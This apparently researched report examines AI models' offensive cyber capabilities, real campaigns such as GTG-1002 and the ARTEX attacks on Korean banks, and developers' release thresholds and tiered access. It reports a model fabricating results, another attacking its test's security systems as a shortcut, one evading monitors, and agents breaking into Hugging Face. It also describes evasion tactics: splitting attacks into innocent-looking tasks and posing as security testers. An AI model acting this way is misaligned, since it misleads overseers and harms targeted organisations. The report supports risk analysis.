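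These three successes are some evidence against the view that only an engineer can attack industrial equipment. They would be stronger evidence if the range reproduced the obstacles of a particular plant, such as undocumented settings, separate safety controllers and staff who can run the pumps by hand. Cooling Tower is one simulated system, and like The Last Ones it had no defenders. Completing it shows only that a model can carry an attack through to a control system in a laboratory.

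None of these three ranges represents a bank or a payment system. Some of the results probably apply to banks, because they also run company networks with Windows machines and administrator accounts. But the simulated attack on Zero Energy ended when the model obtained the administrator's password hash. An attacker stealing from a bank would still have to create a payment that passes the fraud checks, and one trying to corrupt account records would have to go unnoticed for weeks. To study systemic risk, a range would also need several banks that owe each other money and share a supplier.

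AISI's ranges lack the security teams that large banks usually have, so they are weakest as evidence on the question that matters most to a bank, which is whether a model could succeed against active defenders. A CBEST test in which the testers used a frontier model would be better evidence, because the testers would face the bank's real defenders.

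## What have real attackers gained from AI models so far?

Attackers have used AI models to attack more organisations in less time, and some probably lacked the skill to do so without AI. Most of their methods were familiar, and they used models that anyone could buy or download. The evidence is patchy. Much of it comes from companies that sell AI models or security services, and some is available only because an attacker left files where researchers could read them.

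### What would count as uplift?

Finding an AI tool on a criminal's computer doesn't prove that the tool helped, because criminals already had powerful ordinary tools, such as scanners that test thousands of addresses for known flaws. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's threat intelligence team looks for signs that AI helped in the speed, scale and depth of an attack.

More victims, faster intrusions, less skilled attackers or a new kind of attack could each be a sign of uplift, but each needs a baseline. If a gang went from breaking into three companies a month to 20 a month after adopting a model, that would be good evidence, unless it had also recruited ten new members. Speed alone proves little. CrowdStrike (2026) describes criminals who deceive employees by phone and who once went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, but it doesn't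 attribute that speed to a model. Break-ins caused by developers' own tests don't count as uplift, because no attacker gains from them.

Developers and victims each see only part of an attack. Anthropic can examine what people ask Claude to do, but not what the same people ask another company's model. A bank sees logins and web requests, which can look much the same whether a person, a script or a model sent them. Some attackers steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense, so the developer sees what looks like a legitimate customer. Anthropic found one political hacker who had worked this way for a month. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer can't see what they ask it to do.

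Counts of misuse are hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3 percent of them had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These figures cover only the accounts that Anthropic caught, and they don't show how many organisations the account holders broke into.

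### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code. It called the group responsible GTG-1002 and accused the Chinese state of sponsoring the group. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), confirms only a "handful" of intrusions.

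The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as checking whether a password worked. Claude searched for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators decided when to move from scouting to attack and which data to take.

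Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. At ten minutes for every four hours of Claude's work, one operator could in principle supervise 24 targets at once. The real number would be lower, because operators had to check Claude's results, which were often exaggerated and sometimes fabricated. Some passwords it reported obtaining didn't work, and some of its supposed discoveries were public information.

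The 80 to 90 percent figure is the model's share of the work, which it could do without achieving more than people would have. The group relied mainly on open-source tools, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many of the 30 targets a skilled team would have broken into with those tools alone. Anthropic infers the model's autonomy partly from the request rate, which peaked at several per second. A person couldn't type requests that fast, but ordinary scanners can send them at least as quickly.

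Anthropic's report names no victim and lists no technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would let other companies check their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised this omission and thought existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for how much of the work the model did, though neither objection shows that the campaign didn't happen. Anthropic did publish indicators for several cases in its September 2026 report.

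### The attacks on Korean financial firms

Between 27 September and 1 October 2026, attacks hit South Korean banks and other financial firms. At least seven firms lost personal data on about 68,000 customers and employees, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *韩国金融业接连遭黑客攻击 AI自主渗透工具浮出水面*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) put the number affected at about 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank and about 25,000 at Shinhan Bank. Hana Bank reported only 89.

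The attacker used ARTEX, a free penetration-testing tool that a developer calling himself Autumn-27 had published in July. ARTEX has no AI model of its own. The operator types in a goal, an outside model plans the steps, and ARTEX's agents carry them out. This makes it a scaffold much like those laboratories use in tests.

On 2 October, researchers had found only the name of the tool, ARTEX, in the page titles of servers with suspected links to the attacks. Kiến Thức's *Vụ 7 tổ chức tài chính Hàn Quốc bị tấn công* pointed out that this didn't prove AI had taken part. Korea's Financial Security Institute then confirmed traces of ARTEX by working back from Shinhan's logs. An institute official stressed that a person had directed the attack. The other banks found signs of intrusion only after the institute sent them the attacking addresses. Police were analysing 28 such addresses in about 12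 countries, many of which probably concealed the attacker's real location. They had not identified a suspect by early October.

CrowdStrike learned which models the attacker used because the attacker left folders open on two servers. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a cheap Chinese model, and the attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026). Claude Code can run other companies' models, so the attacker's use of it doesn't show that Anthropic's model did any of the hacking. The attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data, and requested a résumé that presented the campaign's results. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, but did not link the attacks to any known group.

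Korean security firms see the attacker's method as familiar scanning and repeated queries, made faster by AI automation, according to Min (2026). The attacker avoided the banks' core systems and broke into less protected ones, such as a service that brokers use to check loan applications.

In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, says human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. Punto Informatico's *Hacker usa l'AI per attaccare le banche, ma Claude lo tradisce* reports that Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Reuters the attacker had fairly limited skills and probably couldn't have run the campaign without AI. These are expert opinions about what would have happened without AI, and the recovered files don't show how much of the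 work the tool did on its own. But a seemingly mediocre hacker stole data from several banks within days, which is fairly good evidence that AI made the attacker more capable.

### A gang before and after it adopted AI

A separate Korean case allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Police arrested seven people whom they accuse of hacking about 90 organisations, including hospitals and universities, between September 2025 and October 2026. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*, the alleged ringleader began using generative AI extensively in August 2026, which greatly expanded the operation.

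*Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that police suspect the gang used AI against 60 of its targets. If all 60 attacks came after July, the gang went from about 3 targets a month to about 24. Police have not dated each attack, so the true increase may be smaller. Extra members probably don't explain the increase, since police arrested the other six suspects between July and September. But the ringleader had learned hacking partly by running mock attacks for a security company, so the case is better evidence that AI helps a trained hacker attack more targets than that it replaces training.

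### Other attacks on banks and infrastructure

On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, since at least August against sectors including finance, energy, healthcare and telecommunications. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

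In October, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used the AI hacking tool ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and broke into at least nine, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Juno News' *AI cyberattacks target banks worldwide* reported that the targets included telecoms and financial organisations and that the group reached all 200 or more in 11 days. The confirmed success rate is under 5 percent, but a group that can try 18 organisations a day can break into several even if most attempts fail.

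Another group used ARTEX in an attack on ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that other companies rely on. The group tried to sign in to the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 customers, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, iAfrica reported. The attack reached many victims through one compromised supplier. Financial authorities worry about this pattern, although nobody has reported a wider financial disruption from this attack.

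Attackers combined models before ARTEX came out. In June, researchers found an exposed folder from a campaign that they describe in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026). According to Deepwatch, the operators used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Claude Code to run commands, and exploited financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan.

The evidence about physical equipment is weaker. Anthropic reports that criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Iran had used a Chinese model in the October attack on refrigeration in French supermarkets, but that he gave no evidence. The August campaign against Siemens controllers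 is better documented, though the US agencies reported no damage from it.

### Do attackers now exploit flaws sooner?

If models write exploits faster, attackers should need less time to use a flaw after its disclosure. CrowdStrike looked at attacks between January and June 2026 on flaws with a published proof of concept (code that demonstrates the flaw). In 88 percent of the exploitation it observed, attackers struck within 48 hours of the code's publication.

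This doesn't show that AI sped them up. Once proof-of-concept code is public, an attacker can copy it quickly, with or without an AI model. On 29 April, for example, a researcher published such code for a flaw in Linux. CrowdStrike saw widespread use of it the next day, and about 94 percent of the events in the first 24 hours were tests based on the public code. Activity linked to Belarus appeared just over 20 hours after the disclosure.

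CrowdStrike acknowledges that exploitation was getting faster before frontier models appeared, and it presents the effect of AI as a forecast. The 88 percent figure covers only flaws that were exploited, so it doesn't mean that attackers use most published flaws within two days.

Flaws with a patch but no public proof of concept would provide a better test, because attackers would have to write the exploit themselves, as Mythos Preview did for Firefox. If the delay before exploitation of these flaws fell sharply after a capable model came out, and investigators found traces of that model in the attackers' files, AI would be a likely cause.

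### How well does the field evidence match the laboratory tests?

The Korean attacks offer some evidence on whether AI models can help attackers against defended networks, which simulations without defenders can't test. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent 124 billion won (about $92 million) on information security the previous year, according to Kiến Thức, and the attacker still stole data from all three. ARTEX produces traffic that is easy to notice, but the FBI says its speed leaves defenders little time to respond. The attacks support the worry that models can exploit neglected systems at well-funded organisations. They are much weaker evidence about payment systems, which the attacker is not known to have reached.

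Real attackers have also used models to look for unknown flaws. Anthropic found that a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, had Claude search network equipment software for flaws around the clock. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though a possible zero-day is not yet a working attack. The political hacker with the stolen keys used Claude to write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and broke into at least four sites with it. These cases are closer to the laboratory searches than the Korean attacks are.

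Anthropic nevertheless thinks the help models give across all the steps of an attack is a bigger danger than exploits produced in bulk. This view fits the ARTEX cases and weakens the argument for restricting a model mainly because it is good at producing exploits.

None of the hacking in Anthropic's September report involved Mythos Preview or another model of its class. Restriction and safeguards may have kept those models from attackers, or attackers may not have needed them. ARTEX's users mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and, according to the FBI, had no visible guardrails when users presented an attack as penetration testing. But at least one criminal wanted a better model. A Russian speaker who had previously attacked hotel booking platforms targeted about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic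 says every attempt failed.

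## How does a test result become a decision to restrict a model?

To decide whether a high test score justifies restricting a model, its developer has to judge who might misuse the model's skill, how much it would add to what they can already do, and whether the safeguards would stop them. In the main decisions of 2026, outside testers confirmed much of what developers had claimed about their models' skill, but they could check far less of the reasoning developers used to decide on release given that skill.

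### From a threat model to a release

The reasoning starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack what and how an AI model would help the attacker. For the water company, the attacker might be a criminal gang without a controls engineer, and the harm might be a week without running water. The threat model determines which tests matter. If the gang's main difficulty is getting from the office network to the pumps, an AI model's score on browser exploits is weak evidence about the danger.

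OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophes the company wants its safeguards to prevent: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a major break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI considers both small groups and well-resourced attackers. It also plans for users who split an attack into permissible steps across several accounts, thieves who take over a trusted customer's account, and a model that attacks someone without being asked.

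The developer then compares the model with a capability threshold, a level at which it has said it will require stronger protections. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first runs automated tests on every new frontier model. For each test, it has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a closer study. The group also considers how reliable the tests were, so the scores alone don't settle the decision.

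OpenAI's thresholds are inconsistent about uplift, the help a model gives beyond what other tools provide. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. The cyber thresholds include no such comparison, so a model could reach one even if attackers already had an equally good tool. OpenAI considers other companies' models later, when it judges the safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, it assessed whether the model would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to cause each of three catastrophes, but its published threat model gives no figure for the reduction.

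If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the ways severe harm could still occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. To show that malicious users won't cause such harm, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, further testing or different conditions, such as narrower access. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

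Two companies with equally capable models can therefore reach different decisions. A company that trusts its filters may sell its model to everyone, while one whose filters aren't ready may give its model to only 50 partners.

### What do High and Critical mean?

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can do this by automating either whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases such a model.

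A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools, it "can identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It must do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.
- It "can devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person has told it no more than the general aim.

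OpenAI rates a model High if it could lead to more of the attacks that already happen, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. A Critical model therefore needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

These definitions leave a lot to judgement, because the framework doesn't define how many systems count as "many" or how strong a "hardened" one must be. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High as covering models that can develop working zero-day exploits for remote attacks on well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. A model that can develop such exploits is already close to Critical, which differs mainly in the number of systems, the range of flaws and the absence of human help.

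OpenAI has also changed how a rating limits release. Under an earlier version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company could release only models that scored "medium" or below after accounting for safeguards. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI rates capability separately and then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The practical difference may be small, since good enough safeguards could have brought a dangerous model down to "medium" under the old rule, but OpenAI can now release a model while still rating it Critical.

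OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, conclude that relaxing its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its own safeguards must stay stricter than the competitor's.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 came closer to measuring uplift than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was a model that could cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold, but it listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate and mentioned tiered access and phased release as possible responses. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these versions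 are not evidence of the current rules.

### Why did Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview?

In March 2026, a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally exposed described its Mythos model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies ... access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*.

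Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and thought the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It wanted defenders to start repairing software before that happened. It also hoped to release models of the same class widely once it had new safeguards, so in effect it judged this model too capable for its safeguards at the time.

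Anthropic's written policy does not seem to have required the decision to restrict the model. The reasons Nolan quotes concern the danger and the need to help defenders, and none refers to a threshold the model had crossed. The 2024 policy also presented tiered access only as something to consider. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic had revised the policy by April 2026.

The question matters for predicting what Anthropic will do next. A company that restricts a model voluntarily can act before its rules cover a new danger, but it can also lift the restriction without breaking a promise.

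### How could OpenAI call GPT-6 Astra Critical and still release it?

OpenAI restricted the use of GPT-6 Astra before it was sure of the model's rating. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 7 August that, based on recent tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI paused internal work on the model where that work didn't meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

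OpenAI's own framework seemed to require more. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would be good enough. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI had not yet made that update on 18 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it needed to go beyond its current framework and would revise it. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It cited the evidence about Astra and an incident in which OpenAI agents running a cyber test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

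OpenAI continued smaller training runs, so it did not halt development completely. It could argue that the stricter controls it introduced in August were the standards its rule called for. Outsiders can't easily test this argument, because the 2025 framework doesn't describe a Critical standard.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In one of the tests behind the rating, OpenAI asked the model to break into a browser and the core of an operating system. The model could run up to 64 assistant agents at once, and OpenAI's experts could intervene for safety but could not suggest ideas. Within 12 hours, it had found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary account. In another test, it beat 10 of 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal software, and OpenAI reports that all but one of the flaws in that test were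 zero-days. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, beat one of the targets.

These results are good evidence that the model could work without human help. They are less clear evidence that it could attack "many hardened real-world critical systems", because neither test involved a power station or a payment system, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI may have chosen the higher rating as a precaution, or it may define "hardened" less strictly than Irregular does.

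OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, someone who made ten independent attempts would get through at least once about 59 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and over 99 percent of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker usually needs more than one answer. The scores also appear to measure only the model's own refusals, before classifiers and account monitoring. The case for release therefore depends heavily on those other safeguards.

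The public version is much less capable than the rating suggests. It completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92 percent for approved defenders with Daybreak Blue access. On requests to simulate an attack, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 percent. OpenAI first gave help with these requests to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

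Filtering users' requests doesn't prevent a model from attacking someone on its own initiative. OpenAI tested for this by setting hard exploit tasks and leaving the surrounding security systems as a possible shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted those systems in 56 percent of tests that simulated the original task, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the system card also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Astra's result in the shortcut test is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI could be sure that its monitors would catch bad behaviour.

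### Did GPT-6.2 put the same capability on open sale?

PYMNTS and OpenAI seem to contradict each other about the November release. PYMNTS wrote that OpenAI restricted its most capable cyber model to vetted security teams, then put models with comparable capabilities "on open sale" two weeks later. It concluded that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as the banks' own defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

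As PYMNTS reported, anyone can buy the new models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra for developers at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI rates both models Critical, so their underlying capability is high.

The capability available to ordinary customers is much lower because OpenAI tightened the default blocks. At launch, it planned to offer reduced refusals for GPT-6.2 Astra only to a smaller group approved for Daybreak Red, the highest tier of its access programme, according to the system card as quoted by Mowshowitz. A defender in a lower tier might get more help from the older model than from Astra.

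The underlying models may not be equally capable either. PYMNTS was apparently referring to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI opened to some Daybreak Red customers in early November. OpenAI says that model outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's browser test but not in Irregular's. These results aren't enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra matches GPT-6 Cyber.

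PYMNTS's warning could still be right about skilled attackers. Infobae reported that both GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI responded by making them refuse more high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz considers only a partial remedy. A model that refuses more honest researchers might still give more help to a criminal who can get around its refusals. OpenAI's statement about permitted work doesn't measure how much help such a criminal would get, so a bank can't take it as proof that attackers will get less from the new model.

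### Can outsiders check the decision?

The most obvious criticism is that developers judge their own models. OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it earns money if it decides they are. Its framework provides for outside testing when the company thinks a release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible".

Outside testers have nevertheless confirmed the central claim about capability. AISI's network tests of Mythos Preview and the two Astra models make it unlikely that the developers invented their models' abilities. Software maintainers can also confirm individual flaws. According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop reported that the software's owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI announced with GPT-6 Cyber, including at least 81 in Firefox.

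The judgement that safeguards are sufficient is much harder to check. OpenAI says external teams tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra, but Irregular's and AISI's published results mostly concern what the models can do. The full safeguards report that OpenAI's leaders relied on is internal, and the public gets a summary. OpenAI says the details could help attackers, which is plausible if they include jailbreaks that nearly worked. That is a weaker reason to withhold the report from a government institute that can keep it confidential.

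The ratings also limit what outsiders can learn. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI has no level above Critical. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol therefore all have the same rating, and a far more dangerous successor would too. Outsiders have to look at individual tests to see whether a new model needs stricter access limits than the last one.

Another suspicion is that companies restrict models partly for marketing. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors that the model is the best. After Fortune revealed Mythos's existence in March, shares in several security companies fell by 5 to 11 percent, Nolan reported. Investors worried that such models would reduce demand for ordinary security products, and they sold before AISI had published any test of the model.

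A developer can gain publicity from a true claim, though, and AISI's tests suggest that this one was largely true. Restriction also costs money. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Capability tests can't reveal a company's motives. They also can't establish that 50 partners was the right number, because that depends on how well the safeguards would have worked with more users.

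### Does any decision put a number on the harm?

No developer appears to have published an estimate of how much damage to infrastructure or finance its restriction would prevent. The developers' documents describe kinds of harm and sometimes their size, but not how likely they are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, names large-scale attacks on critical systems as a risk and mentions that AI might make them easier or more damaging.

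The figures that OpenAI does publish are not fully consistent. The 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. NotPetya cost about $10 billion, well below the financial threshold. But the GPT-6 Astra system card counts a financial break-in with "multibillion-dollar consequences" among its catastrophes. A bank can't tell from these documents whether OpenAI would restrict a model to prevent a $10 billion attack or only a much larger one.

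To decide whether to restrict a model, a developer also needs to estimate how much releasing it would raise the chance of an attack. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of a $50 billion attack on the payment system, and releasing the model without restrictions would raise it to 3 percent. The expected extra loss is 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million a year. If six months of restriction prevented three quarters of the extra loss in that time, it would save about $190 million. If release would raise the chance only to 2.1 percent, the saving would be about $19 million. In either case, the developer would have to weigh the saving against what defenders lost by not having the model.

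The answer thus changes tenfold depending on the estimate of uplift, which a developer can't get from testing the model alone. But if the developer gave a rough range and stated its assumptions, banks and infrastructure operators could challenge the estimate. They know more than an AI company does about how long their services can be down and what an outage would cost.

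## How do tiers of access work in practice?

In a tiered programme, a developer runs much the same model for everyone but blocks less cyber work for users it has checked. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are a single model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, and Anthropic checks them before granting access. Its filters then screen every request.

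Anthropic created the current version of its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026 by merging two schemes. Project Glasswing had given selected organisations access to Mythos models, and an earlier verification programme had relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The new programme has three tiers, and each includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

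### What the classifier blocks at each tier

A cyber classifier sorts requests and answers by the kind of work they involve, and blocks the kinds that a user's tier doesn't allow. Before October, Anthropic used two categories, according to Cycode, a security company in the programme. It blocked work with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware, for everyone. It also blocked by default dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but could allow it for approved users. The new tiers divide dual-use work into smaller categories.

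When a classifier blocks a cyber request to Fable 5.2, the older Claude Opus 4.8 responds instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 4.8 is much worse at writing exploits, so the switch limits what malicious users can gain while still giving legitimate users some help.

Anthropic's help page and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* describe the tiers as follows:

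| Access | Eligible users | Permitted work | Remaining blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Code review, patching known flaws, finding flaws in one's own code, sorting security alerts | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Also incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Most offensive work |
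| Red Team | Organisations with in-house testers, and testing firms; up to 75 users | Also authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, exploit development | Deploying ransomware, damaging physical systems, testing high-risk safety systems |
| Specialized | Organisations authorised to test high-risk systems; up to 25 users | Also authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The fewest; Anthropic's usage policy still applies |

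A bank's testers can use Red Team Access to attack the bank's own payment app. This tier covers ordinary IT systems in critical sectors, according to Anthropic's announcement, which NEX Panamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética* reprinted in Spanish. To attack the network that transfers money between banks, the testers need Specialized Access. They must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

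Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for the highest tier either. Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators, and its announcement lists regional hospitals and municipal utilities among those eligible for it. Defense Access makes sense for the water company in the earlier example, because the company needs help confirming flaws and reading suspicious files far more often than it needs a simulated attack on its pumps.

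Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access, and Anthropic sets no target for how long this takes. Existing Glasswing members move into the tier without a new review for the models they already use. A bank that joined Glasswing early can therefore face fewer blocks than an equally careful bank that applied in October.

### A bank applies

Suppose a bank employs 60 people to defend its systems and a red team of eight, who are authorised to attack those systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. An administrator of the bank's Claude account has to submit the application, with the bank's legal name, address and registration number. The bank also describes its security work and accepts the programme's terms. Anthropic may ask the administrator for a passport or other official photo ID and a live selfie.

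That is most of what Defense Access requires, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, the bank must also prove it has a security programme and a testing team. As evidence of the programme, it can submit the cyber security section of its annual report, a current security certificate, or proof that it has paid outsiders for at least a year to report flaws. It must name the team and its leader, and the testers need professional certifications, published work or a redacted report of a past test. A bank that counts as a critical infrastructure operator must also supply its entry in the sector's registry.

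None of this shows that the testers have permission to attack a particular server. Anthropic therefore asks an in-house team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The confirmation is a promise about future behaviour, and it mainly makes the bank accountable if a tester breaks it.

When banks hire outside testers, as many do for CBEST tests, the testing firm must apply in its own name. A firm without an accreditation or similar proof can qualify by meeting other requirements, including at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and recent evidence of client work. Either way, the firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients. Under the usual arrangement, its staff operate the model and give the bank only results they have reviewed, so the bank never prompts the model or sees its raw answers. This prevents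 an approved firm from reselling access to customers whom Anthropic has never checked.

Anthropic also sets requirements for account security, because a criminal who steals an approved tester's login gets the tester's permissions. Red Team applicants must attest that they use company-controlled devices, limit outgoing network connections and carry out background checks. Their logins must resist phishing, for example by requiring a physical security key that won't work on a fake website. An attestation is the bank's own statement, but Anthropic's software can enforce some of the rules. Red Team Access, for example, stays off in Anthropic's developer console until the bank disables API keys, which would work for anyone who stole them.

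Approval for Red Team Access may take longer than the two-week target, since Anthropic reports high demand. While the bank waits, it gets Defense Access if it qualifies. Approval covers only the Claude account from which the bank applied, as it did under the older programme, according to Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to one successful applicant.

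After approval, the bank's administrator has to give access to the eight testers and keep it from everyone else. In the developer console, each administrator also counts towards the limit of 75. If the bank exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for the 60 defenders and no special access for staff who do no security work.

### Monitoring and removal

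A classifier that checks each request separately can miss an attack whose steps all look legitimate. The GTG-1002 spies exploited this by dividing their work into small tasks, so Anthropic also monitors usage across requests for patterns of misuse. Checking whether one password works is an ordinary task for the bank's red team, but the same request is more suspicious from an account that has already sent requests involving 30 unrelated companies.

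This monitoring needs a record of earlier requests, so by default Anthropic requires members of the programme to let it retain data. By default, it also requires human review of automated safety flags. Human reviewers can consider context that a filter lacks, such as the work described in the bank's application, but they may see a flag only after the model has answered.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the bank's access if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove the bank's access if the bank offers the model's help to customers without approval. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days. A bank that uses the model to respond to break-ins would be wise to keep another tool ready, because it could lose access during an attack if Anthropic mistook the response for misuse.

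### How did Anthropic test the tiers?

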